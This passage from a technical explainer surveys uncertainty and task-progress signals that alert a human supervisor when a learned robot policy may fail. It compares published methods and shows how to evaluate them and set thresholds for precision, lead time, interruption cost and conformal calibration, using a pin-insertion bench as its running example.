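where D is the divergence between modes, V is the average variance within them, and α is a constant. To obtain D, the software takes the average arrow of each mode, calculates 1 minus the cosine of the angle between each pair, and averages the results. Two modes that point in opposite directions give D = 2, two at right angles give D = 1, and two that point the same way give D = 0. When there is only one mode, V alone distinguishes a precise target from a vague one.

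He and colleagues choose the mixture with the highest likelihood, a measure of how well it fits the arrows. A mixture with more modes can always fit at least as well as one with fewer, so anyone building this signal should limit the number of modes or penalize extra ones.

The size of the sampling region also matters. In one test of retraining, He and colleagues scaled every action dimension to run from 0 to 1 and compared four radii. A radius of 0.05 gave a 63 per cent success rate after 20 steps of human help. Radii of 0.01 and 0.1 required more than twice as much help and gave lower success rates. The choice of α had little effect on where in the task the score peaked.

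He and colleagues tested the signal in simulation by counting the steps of human control that a robot needed to complete every run:

| Task | Denoising directions | Denoising loss | ThriftyDAgger | Average length of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting unfamiliar objects | 16.9 | 30.2 | 33.5 | 76.6 |
| Stacking cups | 5.4 | 32.0 | 21.2 | 147.8 |
| Opening a drawer | 8.0 | 16.0 | 17.2 | 114.8 |

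In the cup task, the robot always picked up the first cup but never placed it in the second without help. The uncertainty score was low during the pick-up and high while the robot aligned the cups, which is when a supervisor would need to step in. On four tasks with a real arm, the robot completed every run, with people controlling it for about 8 per cent of the steps.

He and colleagues also tried the plain variance of the diffusion policy's outputs on the cup task. It was highest while the arm approached the first cup, when the robot can follow many slightly different paths without harm, and low when the insertion was going wrong. Displaying the spread of several samples from a diffusion policy could therefore direct a supervisor's attention to the wrong part of the task.

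#### Whether a choice should raise the score

The two denoising signals differ when the policy has a choice between two good actions. The denoising loss should stay low if the policy has learned both, but the divergence between modes rises because each action is a separate mode. He and colleagues acknowledge that the policy need not be uncertain in this case, since it can carry out either action.

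Their drawer task shows why a supervisor might still want a signal. The demonstrations covered three drawers without specifying which one to open. Without help, the robot opened the bottom drawer in 85 of 100 runs and the middle one in the other 15, but never the top one. With the divergence signal, it asked for help when it had to choose a drawer, and it completed the task after a few steps of steering. That request is necessary if the supervisor wants a particular drawer, but the same kind of request would be a false alarm to a supervisor who doesn't mind which way the arm passes the clamp.

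Römer and colleagues avoid such alerts by returning to an ensemble, but they compare how its members generate actions rather than the finished movements. They study policies trained by *flow matching*, a close relative of denoising in which the network outputs a velocity that moves random numbers step by step towards an action. Two members of the ensemble start from the same random numbers. The software moves these numbers using the first member's velocities, and at each intermediate point it also computes the velocity the second member would output.

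The score, called *velocity-field disagreement*, averages the squared difference over all M(M − 1) ordered pairs of members, N points along the path, and several sets of random numbers:

U = average of (s / (1 − s)) · ‖vᵢ(xₛ) − vⱼ(xₛ)‖²

Here s runs from 0 (pure noise) towards 1 (a finished action), xₛ is the intermediate point on member i's path, and vᵢ and vⱼ are the two velocities. The weight s/(1 − s) makes differences near the end of the path count more. Römer and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the exact version of this quantity equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Two members that have both learned to pass the clamp on either side, in the same proportions, should therefore agree. The score estimates epistemic uncertainty, the kind that suitable new demonstrations reduce.

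In simulated and real experiments, this score detected failures 8 percentage points more accurately than existing methods. Computing it requires an ensemble of large models, although a small ensemble was enough.

### Task progress

A score can also come from outside the policy. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) uses a *reward model*, a separate network that estimates from camera images and a written instruction how much of a task is complete, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score estimates progress rather than uncertainty, so it falls when the robot undoes its work, for example by dropping an object, and levels off when the robot is stuck.

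The software looks for these two patterns with *rank correlation*, which is +1 when the estimates rise steadily over time, −1 when they fall steadily, and close to 0 when they have no trend. It calls the supervisor under either of two conditions:

- over the last 75 steps, the correlation is below −0.9 and progress has dropped by at least 0.05 from its highest point;
- over the last 225 steps, the correlation is below 0.

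The minimum drop in the first condition prevents alerts about tiny declines. Each condition applies only after the robot has completed enough steps, so the software cannot report a stall during the first 225 steps.

Li and colleagues compared this rule with both denoising signals and three other methods on four simulated tasks. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failing runs that triggered an alert and the share of successful runs that did not. The progress rule had the highest maximum balanced accuracy on every task, at least 0.96, and no other method matched it on all four. One of the other methods was competitive when alerts had to come early. It measures how far the current observation lies from the training data, using a more flexible model than the Mahalanobis distance.

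The progress rule had an advantage in this test because Li and colleagues selected its settings from 3,600 combinations but varied only one threshold parameter for each rival. They evaluated each choice on runs not used to select it, which limits this advantage.

The rule also triggered later when it was more accurate. At a balanced accuracy of 0.80, it triggered on average 18 to 22 per cent of the way through the time allowed for a task. At 0.95, it triggered 30 to 45 per cent of the way through. These times are measured from the start of the task because nobody had marked when each failure began, so they do not give the lead time.

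The researchers then used the progress rule and the denoising loss to collect corrections on a real arm. A person took over after each alert, and the policy learned from the corrections in two rounds. The table gives the percentage of runs that each policy completed without help.

| Task | Before | Progress rule | Denoising loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack one block on another | 65 | 80 | 70 |
| Put a marker in a cup | 20 | 40 | 40 |
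| Move bread from a toaster to a bowl | 35 | 45 | 30 |
| Remove two objects from a basket | 75 | 90 | 80 |

Each percentage comes from 20 runs, so a 10-point difference is two runs. Li and colleagues also calculated a score that rewards success and penalises the share of runs in which a person intervenes. The progress rule scored higher than the denoising loss in 9 of 12 comparisons, sometimes by very small margins. Li and colleagues observed that the denoising loss often triggered in runs that were going well, especially in the early rounds. The real-arm test did not include the signal from He and colleagues because 20 runs were too few to set its threshold reliably.

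Engineers don't have to adjust the progress rule after retraining the policy. The real-arm tests used settings chosen in simulation. Settings tuned on a single task did not transfer reliably to other tasks, but settings tuned on several tasks did, though their alerts came slightly later.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the rule reacts only once a failure has begun, which makes it unsuitable where failures are dangerous or hard to reverse. *Q-OIL* found that human supervisors tend to step in after progress has stalled, so at the bench the rule would respond about as late as they do. A progress cue could therefore help a supervisor who is looking elsewhere, but would add little for one who is watching closely.

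### Comparing the signals

The published comparisons do not show which signal is best. Lee and colleagues found the denoising loss better than an ensemble, He and colleagues found denoising directions better than the denoising loss, and Li and colleagues found task progress better than both denoising signals. Each group had designed the method that did best in its own test, and the tasks, policies and measures differed. The tests were also about handing control to an expert or collecting training data, so they do not show how well a supervisor would use the same score as a cue.

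However, the methods fail in different ways, so a builder has some basis for choosing among them. An early warning about a tilted pin has to come from the policy or its observations, because progress has not yet stalled. A progress rule could then catch some failures where the policy's own score stays low. The last column of the table is based partly on how each score works and partly on the experiments.

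| Signal | What must be trained or fitted | What the software computes at each step | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble variance | Several policies | An action from each policy, then the variance | Mistakes that all the policies share; unfamiliar states, if varied demonstrations have raised the threshold |
| Mahalanobis distance | A mean and covariance for the policy's features | The distance of the current features from the mean | Failures in states that look familiar |
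| Denoising loss | Nothing beyond a diffusion policy | The prediction error on many noisy copies of the chosen action | Wrong actions that resemble the demonstrations |
| Denoising directions | Nothing beyond a diffusion policy that outputs gripper poses | Arrows for many nearby poses, then their clusters and spread | A single, precise but wrong target |
| Velocity-field disagreement | Several flow-matching policies | Differences between the policies' velocities as they generate actions | Mistakes that all the policies share; poor views that more data would not improve |
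| Task progress | A reward model, which can be a ready-made one | An estimate of progress and its recent trend | Trouble that has not yet slowed or reversed the task |

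## Checking that the signal predicts a need for help

A score can measure uncertainty correctly and still be a poor guide to when a supervisor should step in. The policy may be uncertain in a run that would succeed anyway, and a run may be about to fail in a way that nobody can prevent. The benefit of an intervention at a given moment is the difference between two probabilities:

benefit = P(success with an intervention) − P(success without one)

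The benefit of intervening is close to zero if the pin would go in anyway or has already wedged too tightly for the supervisor to free it, and a clumsy correction can make the benefit negative. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) measures this benefit as the supervisor's success rate minus the policy's, for policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The supervisor is another trained policy. Jiang, Paris and colleagues go further and predict how helpful an intervention would be.

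Uncertainty, coming failure and benefit can separate in four ways.

| Case | Example at the bench | Effect of an uncertainty alert | Benefit from help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain and failing | The policy has never handled brass pins, and this one is tilting | The supervisor looks up while there is time to act | High |
| Uncertain but harmless | The arm could pass a clamp on either side | A false alarm | None |
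| Confident and failing | All the networks agree on a path that ends beside the hole | None, because the score stays low | High, if the supervisor notices |
| Failing beyond help | The pin has wedged, or the hole is too small for it | An interruption that changes nothing | None |

A single run can pass through several of these cases. For example, a tilted brass pin is worth an alert while it is in mid-air, but two seconds later it may be too late for the supervisor to help.

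*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* illustrates both a miss and a false alarm in a driving simulator. The researchers plotted the variance of an ensemble's actions beside an expert's takeovers. When the car in front turned suddenly, the expert judged an intervention necessary, but the variance did not indicate a need for help. At another point, the variance indicated a need for help on a curve that the expert thought the policy could handle. The researchers chose these moments as illustrations, so the examples do not show how common either error is.

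Their alternative, the Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM), learns from the expert's takeovers which of the policy's actions the expert would correct. Policies trained with AIM succeeded in 82 per cent of test drives, compared with 58 per cent for ThriftyDAgger. The expert supplied a similar share of the training steps in both cases (24 and 21 per cent), so the difference in success probably came from the timing of the requests for help. But the expert in these experiments was a trained driving program, and AIM requests help whenever the policy's action differs greatly from the expert's. At the bench, it might call a supervisor who prefers the left side of the clamp every time the arm goes to the right.

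### When uncertainty does predict failure

*Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* tested an uncertainty signal on a physical tissue-handling robot. The robot's policy was an ensemble of five networks trained only in simulation. In trials on chicken muscle, the ensemble's variance barely separated successes from failures, but the change in variance over the first step separated them well, because variance usually fell more sharply in trials that went on to succeed. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two groups was 0.36 for the variance in position and 3.11 for the change in that variance.

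They then set a threshold on this change and ran 40 further trials, half on chicken and half on beef. The counts for the position score were:

| | Intervention needed | No intervention needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot requested help** | 19 | 4 |
| **Robot did not request help** | 2 | 15 |

A person completed the task after every request, so only the two missed failures remained, compared with 21 when the robot worked alone. A score based on rotation caught the same number of failures but produced eight false alarms. Requesting help when either score crossed its threshold caught one more failure and produced nine false alarms.

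The position score did much worse on a new task in which a person controlled one robot arm and the policy controlled the other. It triggered help requests in seven of ten trials, although only one trial needed an intervention. The rotation score triggered one request, in the trial that needed it. The position score's six false alarms in the other nine trials show that its threshold did not suit the new task, but a single failure is too few to establish that rotation is the better signal.

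The researchers also tried Monte Carlo dropout in place of the ensemble. The policy then failed all ten trials on familiar tissue shapes, which the ensemble had always handled. A builder should therefore check that the policy still works with the uncertainty software running.

### When uncertainty is harmless

Many tasks consist of phases, and a policy is often uncertain as it moves from one to the next. Heo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MoE-DAgger*, studied a robot arm that pushed a cube along a shelf in five phases: approach, alignment, push, withdrawal and return. Their policy has one set of outputs for each phase and blends them using five weights that add up to 1. The spread of these weights gives an uncertainty score called *entropy*:

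H = −(1 / log 5) Σ pₖ log pₖ

Here pₖ is the weight on phase k. The score is 0 when one phase has all the weight and 1 when all five have equal weight.

Suppose the arm is in the approach phase. If approach and alignment each have a weight of 0.475 and the other phases share the rest equally, the arm is probably moving on to the next phase. If approach and return have those weights instead, the policy is giving equal weight to starting the task and ending it. The entropy is 0.567 in both cases, which is above the thresholds that Heo and colleagues used.

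Their rule therefore also depends on which phases have the weight. It allows high entropy for up to 1.5 seconds during a transition from the current phase to the next. It triggers a help request if high entropy persists outside such a transition, if the transition takes too long, or if the weight repeatedly shifts back to an earlier phase.

To test the rule, Heo and colleagues recorded 100 runs without intervention, of which 65 failed. For each type of failure, they defined the part of the run in which a request would be relevant. Entropy averaged over a few steps triggered a request in all 100 runs, but the first request fell in the relevant part of a failing run only once. The full rule triggered requests in 59 runs, and the first request fell in the relevant part of a failing run in 46 of them.

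Heo and colleagues also had each method choose the 15 runs that most needed help on each of two shelves. The full rule placed its first request correctly in 83 per cent of its choices, compared with 63 per cent for ensemble disagreement. It chose one of the 35 successful runs, while the ensemble chose six. However, the rule only works for tasks whose phases come in a known order. They also point out that a well-placed request does not prove that help would have worked.

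Changes in the camera image can also raise uncertainty without causing failure. In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty*, mild image noise raised some of the uncertainty scores without an observed drop in success. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) measures both how unfamiliar the observation is and how widely the policy's possible actions vary. In five simulated and real environments, the combination distinguished failures from harmless unfamiliar situations better than existing methods.

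### When a question is enough

A policy may be capable of a task but lack a piece of information, such as which of two holes the supervisor wants filled. The supervisor can supply this in a few words without taking the controls. The method in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, called Uncertainty-Aware Policy Steering, distinguishes this situation from one in which the policy is unable to do what the person wants:

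1. The policy proposes ten possible movements, and a learned simulator predicts the result of each.
2. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text, describes the results and estimates how well each one fits the instruction. It also considers the option "none of the above".
3. The software keeps every option whose estimated probability is high enough.
4. If one movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it requests a takeover.

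The researchers compared this method with human-gated control and with requests based on ensemble disagreement. The table gives the average percentage of steps per run in which the robot used human help.

| Task | Policy steering | Human-gated | Ensemble-gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup in one of two bins (real arm) | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Insert a block in one of two holes (real arm) | 5 | 6 | 26 |
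| Place a nut on a peg (simulation) | 5.8 | 20 | 27 |

The comparison suggests that the ensemble made many of its requests for help on movements that would have turned out well. But the measure counts each question as one step of help, however long the person takes to read and answer it. It also leaves out the time the person spent watching under human-gated control. Half of the instructions were deliberately ambiguous, so questions would help less at a bench with clear work orders.

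### When a confident policy fails

A score based on variation cannot detect a mistake that the policy makes consistently. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* therefore separates erratic failures, in which the policy's intended actions change abruptly over time, from failures in which the policy steadily pursues actions that do not solve the task. Its method detects erratic behaviour from the actions themselves and uses a vision-language model to look for lack of progress. *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025) reports that some uncertainty measures become uninformative for policies that give nearly the same output every time. A score that works for one policy may therefore not work for its replacement.

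Software that checks the policy can be overconfident too. In the cup task, *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* also tested a vision-language model without the step that keeps several options open. The model had to pick a movement, and in 8 of 20 trials with ambiguous instructions it picked one that failed. When it had that step and could ask questions, the number of failures fell to 2.

Lowering the threshold is a poor way to catch these failures, because their scores may be lower than those of many successful runs. Detecting them requires a separate signal, such as task progress.

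### When help comes too late

*RESCUE* (2026) examines whether alarms come while a failure is still preventable, and finds that they often come after the last chance to recover. The researchers returned to saved states from 66 failed simulated runs and either let the policy continue or ran a scripted recovery. Continuing gave a usable point of recovery in 14 of the runs, the scripted recovery gave one in 33, and neither did in 32. Where recovery was possible, the median last chance came at step 44 of 220 if the policy continued and at step 64 with the script.

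A human supervisor may rescue a run that a script cannot, so these numbers are not limits for human help. They show that the last moment when help is useful depends on the kind of help available. A supervisor who can only stop the arm needs an earlier alert than one who can also straighten the pin.

### Recording and marking test runs

A builder can check a signal in five steps:

1. Run the policy without intervention and record its score at every step, along with video and the final outcome.
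2. Mark when each failure happened.
3. Estimate the last moment at which the available help would have prevented it.
4. Replay the scores and note when an alert would have sounded.
5. Calculate how well the score ranks the runs, what share of alerts would be worth acting on, and how much warning they would give.

The test runs must be separate from those used to build the score or choose its threshold. Neighbouring moments in a run look alike, so the builder should put each run entirely in one set or the other.

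Failures do not always have a clear starting point. *SAFE* (2025) asked annotators to mark the moment when they thought a person should take over. That moment is easy to identify when a robot breaks something, but harder when it keeps retrying a grasp. In such cases, the annotators waited until the robot had been stuck for a few seconds or had retried several times. If a run looked promising but timed out, they marked its end. Late marks make a detector's warnings look earlier than they are.

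In simulation, a builder can estimate the last useful moment by rerunning the policy from chosen points. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) restores the simulator to a chosen moment, lets the policy continue four times with some randomness, and records the share of attempts that succeed. The researchers needed 3,509 extra runs to examine 51 failures this way. They used only 25 of those failures to evaluate early warning, partly because a continuation that starts late may fail by running out of time. The method shows how long the policy could still have recovered by itself, but a supervisor might be able to help for longer.

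A physical bench has no saved states to restore, so the builder could instead start many insertions with the pin at a known tilt, have the supervisor take over at different depths, and let some runs continue without help for comparison. Limiting the gripper's force would reduce the damage.

### Ranking quality

The usual measure of ranking is the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of failures caught against the share of successful runs with a false alarm as the threshold falls. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen failing run has a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. For example, if three failing runs score 9, 7 and 4 and two successful runs score 5 and 2, five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83.

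In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) applied this measure to individual steps. They covered part of the simulated camera image with a black rectangle, which reduced the success of OpenVLA, a publicly released robot policy, from 57 to 17 runs in 100. They then trained a simple classifier on activity inside the policy's network to recognise the steps just before a failure. Within the failed runs, it ranked the last 15 steps before the failure above other steps with an AUROC of 0.972. The variance of the policy's actions under small changes to the image did no better than chance, at 0.496. When they shifted the image instead of covering part of it, the classifier's AUROC was 0.689.

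The 0.972 figure probably overstates how well the classifier would work on new runs, because the training and test runs began from the same positions. The steps before a failure also tend to come late in a run, so a signal that only tracked elapsed time might rank steps well. Mahato and Ren acknowledge that their classifier may respond to task progress. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* reduces this problem by comparing failing and successful runs at matching times. A builder can also check whether the score ranks steps better than elapsed time does.

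### Precision at the true failure rate

AUROC does not depend on how often the robot fails, but the supervisor's experience of an alert does. *Precision* is the share of alerts that are correct. If the robot fails in a fraction r of runs, and alerts occur in a fraction h of failing runs and a fraction f of successful ones, then

precision = r·h / (r·h + (1 − r)·f)

*If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) reports a failure detector with an AUROC of 0.977 on 2,772 simulated runs, of which 135 failed. The next table gives the precision in each test, calculated from the paper's published rates at two thresholds and from those of the surgical position score. The last column gives the precision each detector would have at a bench where one pin in 200 jams, if it worked equally well there.

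| Detector | Failures caught | Successful runs with an alert | Precision in the test | Precision at the bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backtrack, higher threshold | 80% | 2.0% | 67% | 17% |
| Backtrack, lower threshold | 96% | 6.1% | 45% | 7% |
| Surgical position score | 90% | 21% | 83% | 2% |

The surgical score has the highest precision in its own test because the robot failed in more than half of the trials, but it would have the lowest precision at the bench.

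An eight-hour shift at two insertions a minute contains 960 insertions and about five jams. At the higher Backtrack threshold, the supervisor would hear about four correct alerts and 19 false ones. The lower threshold would catch most of the remaining jams but raise the number of false alerts to 58. False alerts outnumber correct ones at both thresholds, despite an AUROC of 0.977, because successful insertions are so common that even a small fraction of them outnumbers the jams.

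Mahato and Ren found a similar gap. Their classifier's average precision across thresholds was about 0.35. They set a warning threshold using runs with unaltered images, and the classifier gave 3.32 warnings per run on those same runs. Some of these warnings may have been justified, since the policy often failed on unaltered images too. But new runs might produce more warnings, because the threshold wasn't fitted to them.

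Collecting 50 natural jams at the bench would take about 10,000 insertions, or 83 hours. The builder can reasonably provoke failures instead, provided that they calculate precision using the normal failure rate. *SentryVLA* (2026), for example, tests its scores on 20 successful and 20 failed runs of each of six real tasks. That design can show how well a score ranks runs, but 20 successes are too few to estimate a low false-alarm rate. Even if none of the 20 triggered an alert, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 14 per cent.

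Precision also depends on what counts as a correct alert. If the purpose is to save pins, an alert about a pin that nobody could have saved is a false alarm. The builder should calculate precision twice, first counting alerts about any failure as correct, then only alerts about failures that help could have prevented. If the second figure is much lower, the signal detects trouble too late or detects a kind that help can't prevent.

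### Lead time

An alert that comes after the last useful moment has a negative lead time. The builder should report the distribution of lead times as well as their average, because a few very early alerts can make the average look good even when many alerts are late. Missed failures have no lead time, and omitting them without saying so would make a detector that catches only slow failures look good.

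Studies often measure warning time up to the failure itself, which can overstate how long a supervisor has to help. *LM-X* (2026) gives warnings when a policy's uncertainty rises sharply. Across seven real tasks, at a setting that allowed 10 per cent false alarms, its warnings came an average of 0.93 seconds before failure, or 1.54 seconds if the policy had first trained on a larger dataset. If a pin becomes impossible to free half a second before the recorded failure, even the longer average leaves the supervisor about one second. If the 10 per cent means that one in ten successful insertions triggers a false alarm, the supervisor would get one about every five minutes.

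Lowering the threshold usually gives earlier alerts but also more false ones, so a lead time means little without the false-alarm rate at the same setting. *ActProbe* (2026) compares detectors on both accuracy and timeliness across a range of settings. A builder can do the same by plotting precision against the share of preventable failures that trigger an alert at least one second before the last moment when intervening could help, then repeating the plot for two and three seconds.

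## Setting the threshold and the timing

Someone has to choose the uncertainty score at which the alert tone sounds. A low threshold interrupts the supervisor often, and a high one misses some failures, such as jammed pins. The choice depends on how disruptive an interruption is and how serious a failure is.

### When a cue is worth its cost

Suppose that the policy, left alone, will fail with probability p, and that help from the supervisor would avert the failure with probability a. A failure costs L and an interruption costs c, in the same unit. Without a cue, the expected loss is p × L. With a cue, the supervisor pays c for certain and a failure still follows with probability p × (1 − a), so the expected loss is c + p × (1 − a) × L. The cue is therefore the cheaper choice when

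p × a × L > c

If looking up takes the supervisor away from other work for three seconds and a jam wastes a minute, then c = 1 and L = 20, in units of three seconds. When help always works (a = 1), the cut-off is p = 1/20 = 0.05. When help works only half the time (a = 0.5), the cut-off rises to 0.10, because help fails after half of the justified alerts.

If intervening never does harm, p × a equals the benefit of intervening as defined in the previous section. If the supervisor would spoil a fraction b of the runs that would have succeeded, the condition becomes p × a × L − (1 − p) × b × L > c. With a = 1 and b = 0.02, the cut-off rises from 0.05 to about 0.07.

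The rule needs a probability, but most scores, such as an ensemble variance of 1.4, are not probabilities. To estimate how often failure follows a given score, the builder can sort moments from the test runs into bands by score, calculate the fraction in each band that were followed by a failure, and put the threshold at the lowest band where that fraction exceeds the cut-off. At a bench where one pin in 200 jams, the average insertion has p = 0.005, so an alert is worthwhile only if the score can be used to identify insertions at least ten times as risky as the average.

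### A worked example

In this invented example, a shift contains 1,000 ten-second windows, and the robot needs help in 20 of them. The builder can choose a loose or a strict threshold. The loose one catches 90 per cent of the windows where the robot needs help and gives a false alarm in 10 per cent of the others. The strict one catches 70 per cent and gives a false alarm in 2 per cent of the others. As before, L = 20, c = 1 and a = 1.

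| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold | No cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed interventions caught | 18 | 14 | 0 |
| False alarms | 98 | 19.6 | 0 |
| Cues in total | 116 | about 34 | 0 |
| Share of cues that are right | 16% | 42% | – |
| Cost of interruptions | 116 | 34 | 0 |
| Cost of failures | 40 | 120 | 400 |
| Total cost | 156 | 154 | 400 |

Compared with having no cue, both thresholds cut the cost by more than half, and by almost the same amount. But the supervisor would experience them very differently. The windows add up to about two hours and 47 minutes, so on average the loose threshold gives a cue every minute and a half and the strict one every five minutes.

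The near tie follows from the cost rule. Moving from the strict to the loose threshold adds about 82 cues and catches four more failures, so 4.9 per cent of the added cues are correct, just under the cut-off of 5 per cent. For a builder deciding whether to lower a threshold, the precision of the added cues is a better guide than the precision of all cues, which can stay well above the cut-off even when the added cues fall below it.

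Which threshold is better depends on L, the loss assigned to each failure. The loose threshold is better when L is 30, with a loss of 176 against 214 for the strict one, but the strict threshold is better when L is 10, with a loss of 94 against 136.

The example also rests on assumptions that favour cues, and the loose threshold in particular. It assumes that the supervisor catches no failures without a cue. If the supervisor noticed half of the uncued failures, the costs would fall to 136 for the loose threshold, 94 for the strict one and 200 without cues. The example also assumes that every cue comes in time and that help always works. With a = 0.5, the loose threshold costs 336 and the strict one 294. Finally, it assigns the same cost to every interruption and assumes that the supervisor responds to all of them, although people may stop responding after many false alarms.

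### Taking the threshold from past takeovers

Estimating p requires many recorded failures, which builders often lack. Kelly and colleagues used the supervisor's behaviour instead in their 2018 method, HG-DAgger. A driver took over whenever the learned policy steered towards danger, and software logged a measure of the policy's uncertainty, called doubt, at that instant. To compute doubt, the software takes the variance of each output (here steering and speed) across the ensemble, squares these variances, adds them and takes the square root. The threshold is the mean of the last quarter of the log. After 40 takeovers, for example, it would be the average doubt at the final ten. They excluded earlier entries because those came from less trained versions of the policy, which were less like the finished one.

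A test of the threshold in a driving simulator used a two-lane road with parked cars in the way. The trained policy started some runs in states with doubt below the threshold and others in states above it. Both groups came from the same limited range of positions, headings and speeds, so the high-doubt group did not consist of hopeless cases. The policy collided about once every 1,650 metres when it started below the threshold (0.607 × 10⁻³ collisions per metre) and about once every 133 metres when it started above it (7.533 × 10⁻³). It also left the road about 20 times as often when it started above the threshold.

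A second test used 40 random arrangements of obstacles to compare the region judged safe with the free space on the road. The learned threshold was close to the best on every measure. A slightly higher threshold marked dangerous places as safe, and a lower one did the opposite.

These tests show that the threshold separates risky states from safe ones, but not that it would work as a cue. The driver never saw the doubt signal, so the study has no evidence about how a person would respond to it. Kelly and colleagues used the signal to assess the finished policy, and proposed that in later work it should trigger a switch to a more cautious controller.

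The alert would also come too late, because the doubt score logged at a takeover already includes the human's delay. Suppose the score at the bench starts to climb when the pin tilts, and the supervisor needs two seconds to notice and grip the controller. The logged score is then from two seconds after the trouble began, and an alert set at that value would sound when the supervisor was already moving. Because the threshold is a mean, many takeovers happened at lower scores, and in those cases the alert would have come even later or not at all.

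A builder could instead log the score from a few seconds before each takeover. This gives a lower threshold and more false alarms, since scores from before the trouble are closer to ordinary ones. The takeovers should also come from sessions without alerts. Otherwise, supervisors will tend to take over just after an alert, and the logged scores will mostly reproduce the old threshold.

### Fixing a budget of interruptions

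Another approach sets the threshold according to how often the supervisor is willing to be interrupted. In ThriftyDAgger, by Hoque and colleagues, the user chooses a budget α, the desired share of time steps at which the robot requests help. The software sets the threshold at the (1 − α) quantile of the scores of all states the policy has visited. With α = 0.01, only the highest 1 per cent of past scores lie above it. No one has to label failures, and the software can recompute the threshold after each retraining.

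The budget is set as a share of time steps, but a single alert can span many steps. If the software computes ten scores a second, an eight-hour shift contains 288,000 of them, and 1 per cent is 2,880. High scores come in clusters, so if each cluster lasts two seconds, the supervisor hears 144 alerts, or one every 3 minutes and 20 seconds on average. The builder should therefore replay recorded runs and count the alerts. ThriftyDAgger also applies the quantile to two scores, novelty and risk, and either can trigger a request. The share of steps that trigger a request can approach 2α if the two scores tend to peak at different moments.

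Hoque and colleagues note that limiting the number of handovers limits the supervisor's burden if the switch takes up most of the intervention time. That condition is plausible for a supervisor who has to walk over to the robot, but less plausible for one who already holds the controller and faces a long correction.

A budget makes sense where the supervisor's attention is scarce, but it does not show that the interruptions are worthwhile. If retraining halves the failure rate and the builder recomputes the quantile, the supervisor will get alerts as often as before. If a box of unfamiliar pins arrives, scores rise and the alerts exceed the budget. The builder can check the budget against the cost rule. On a bench where L is 20 times c, the budget is too generous if fewer than 5 per cent of the alerts precede a preventable jam.

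### Conformal calibration

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that turns a set of past scores into a threshold with a stated error rate. To limit false alarms, the builder proceeds as follows:

1. Record N successful runs that played no part in building the score.
2. Find the highest score in each run.
3. Sort these N values from lowest to highest.
4. Take the value in position k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where ε is the false-alarm rate the builder will accept.

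With 99 successful insertions and ε = 0.05, k is 95, so the 95th value becomes the threshold. If the next successful insertion comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the probability that it exceeds the threshold is at most 5 per cent. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution or the quality of the score.

A false-alert rate of five per cent is high for a busy bench, since it allows 48 false alerts in a shift with about 955 good insertions. To reduce that to one an hour, the builder needs ε = 1/120 and at least 119 successful runs, which take about an hour to collect. In their tests, Römer and colleagues used the 0.9 quantile of the highest scores. That is reasonable for comparing detectors, but it would interrupt this supervisor every five minutes.

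The guarantee also holds on average across many possible sets of calibration runs (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025, *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*). For any one set of 99 runs, the true false-alarm rate could easily be 3 or 7 per cent. To make the threshold depend less on which runs the builder chooses, *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) fits it on 32 random halves of the available runs and averages the results.

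A constant threshold has to be above the highest score in nearly every successful run, so it can be too high for the parts of a run where the score is normally low. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* calls this choice simple but conservative. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses a threshold that follows the usual course of the score through a successful run. At the bench, such a threshold could allow high variance while the arm passes the clamp and much less during the descent. *Robot-WATCHDOG* treats its error rate as approximate because it omits the finite-sample correction (the "+ 1" in step 4).

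The requirement that new runs resemble the calibration runs is more important. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* warns that changes in the surroundings or in operator behaviour, worn hardware and drifting sensors can violate it. A delivery of brass pins would also violate it. The builder should keep counting false alarms after installation and recalibrate when their rate departs from the promised one.

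#### Limiting misses instead

A limit on false alarms doesn't limit missed failures, because a score that never triggers an alarm also meets it. To limit misses, the builder can apply the same ranking argument to runs that failed. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, used this method to tune warnings for drivers and for a grasping robot, and needed as few as 1/ε examples to keep the miss rate to ε. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) used movements that had spilled a bottle to set the threshold at which a backup controller takes over.

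Feldman and colleagues had a person watch runs and stop each one when it became unsafe. Their software stores the state at each stop. During later runs, it gives a warning when the distance from the current state to the nearest stored state falls below a calibrated limit. If future failures resemble the recorded ones, the system misses at most a fraction ε of them on average. They applied it to a drone whose policy sometimes failed to steer through a gate.

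The person can stop a run when a collision looks imminent, or the builder can later mark a state several steps before the failure. Either choice makes the warning come earlier, so this method is more useful for cueing an intervention than one that learns only from the moment of failure.

Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 5 per cent requires at least 19 failures. At a bench where one insertion in 200 jams, that many would take about 32 hours to occur naturally. Provoked failures are quicker to collect, but the guarantee then covers only failures of the provoked kind. The guarantee also holds for any score, so a poor score will meet it by raising many false alarms.

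#### Updating the estimate during use

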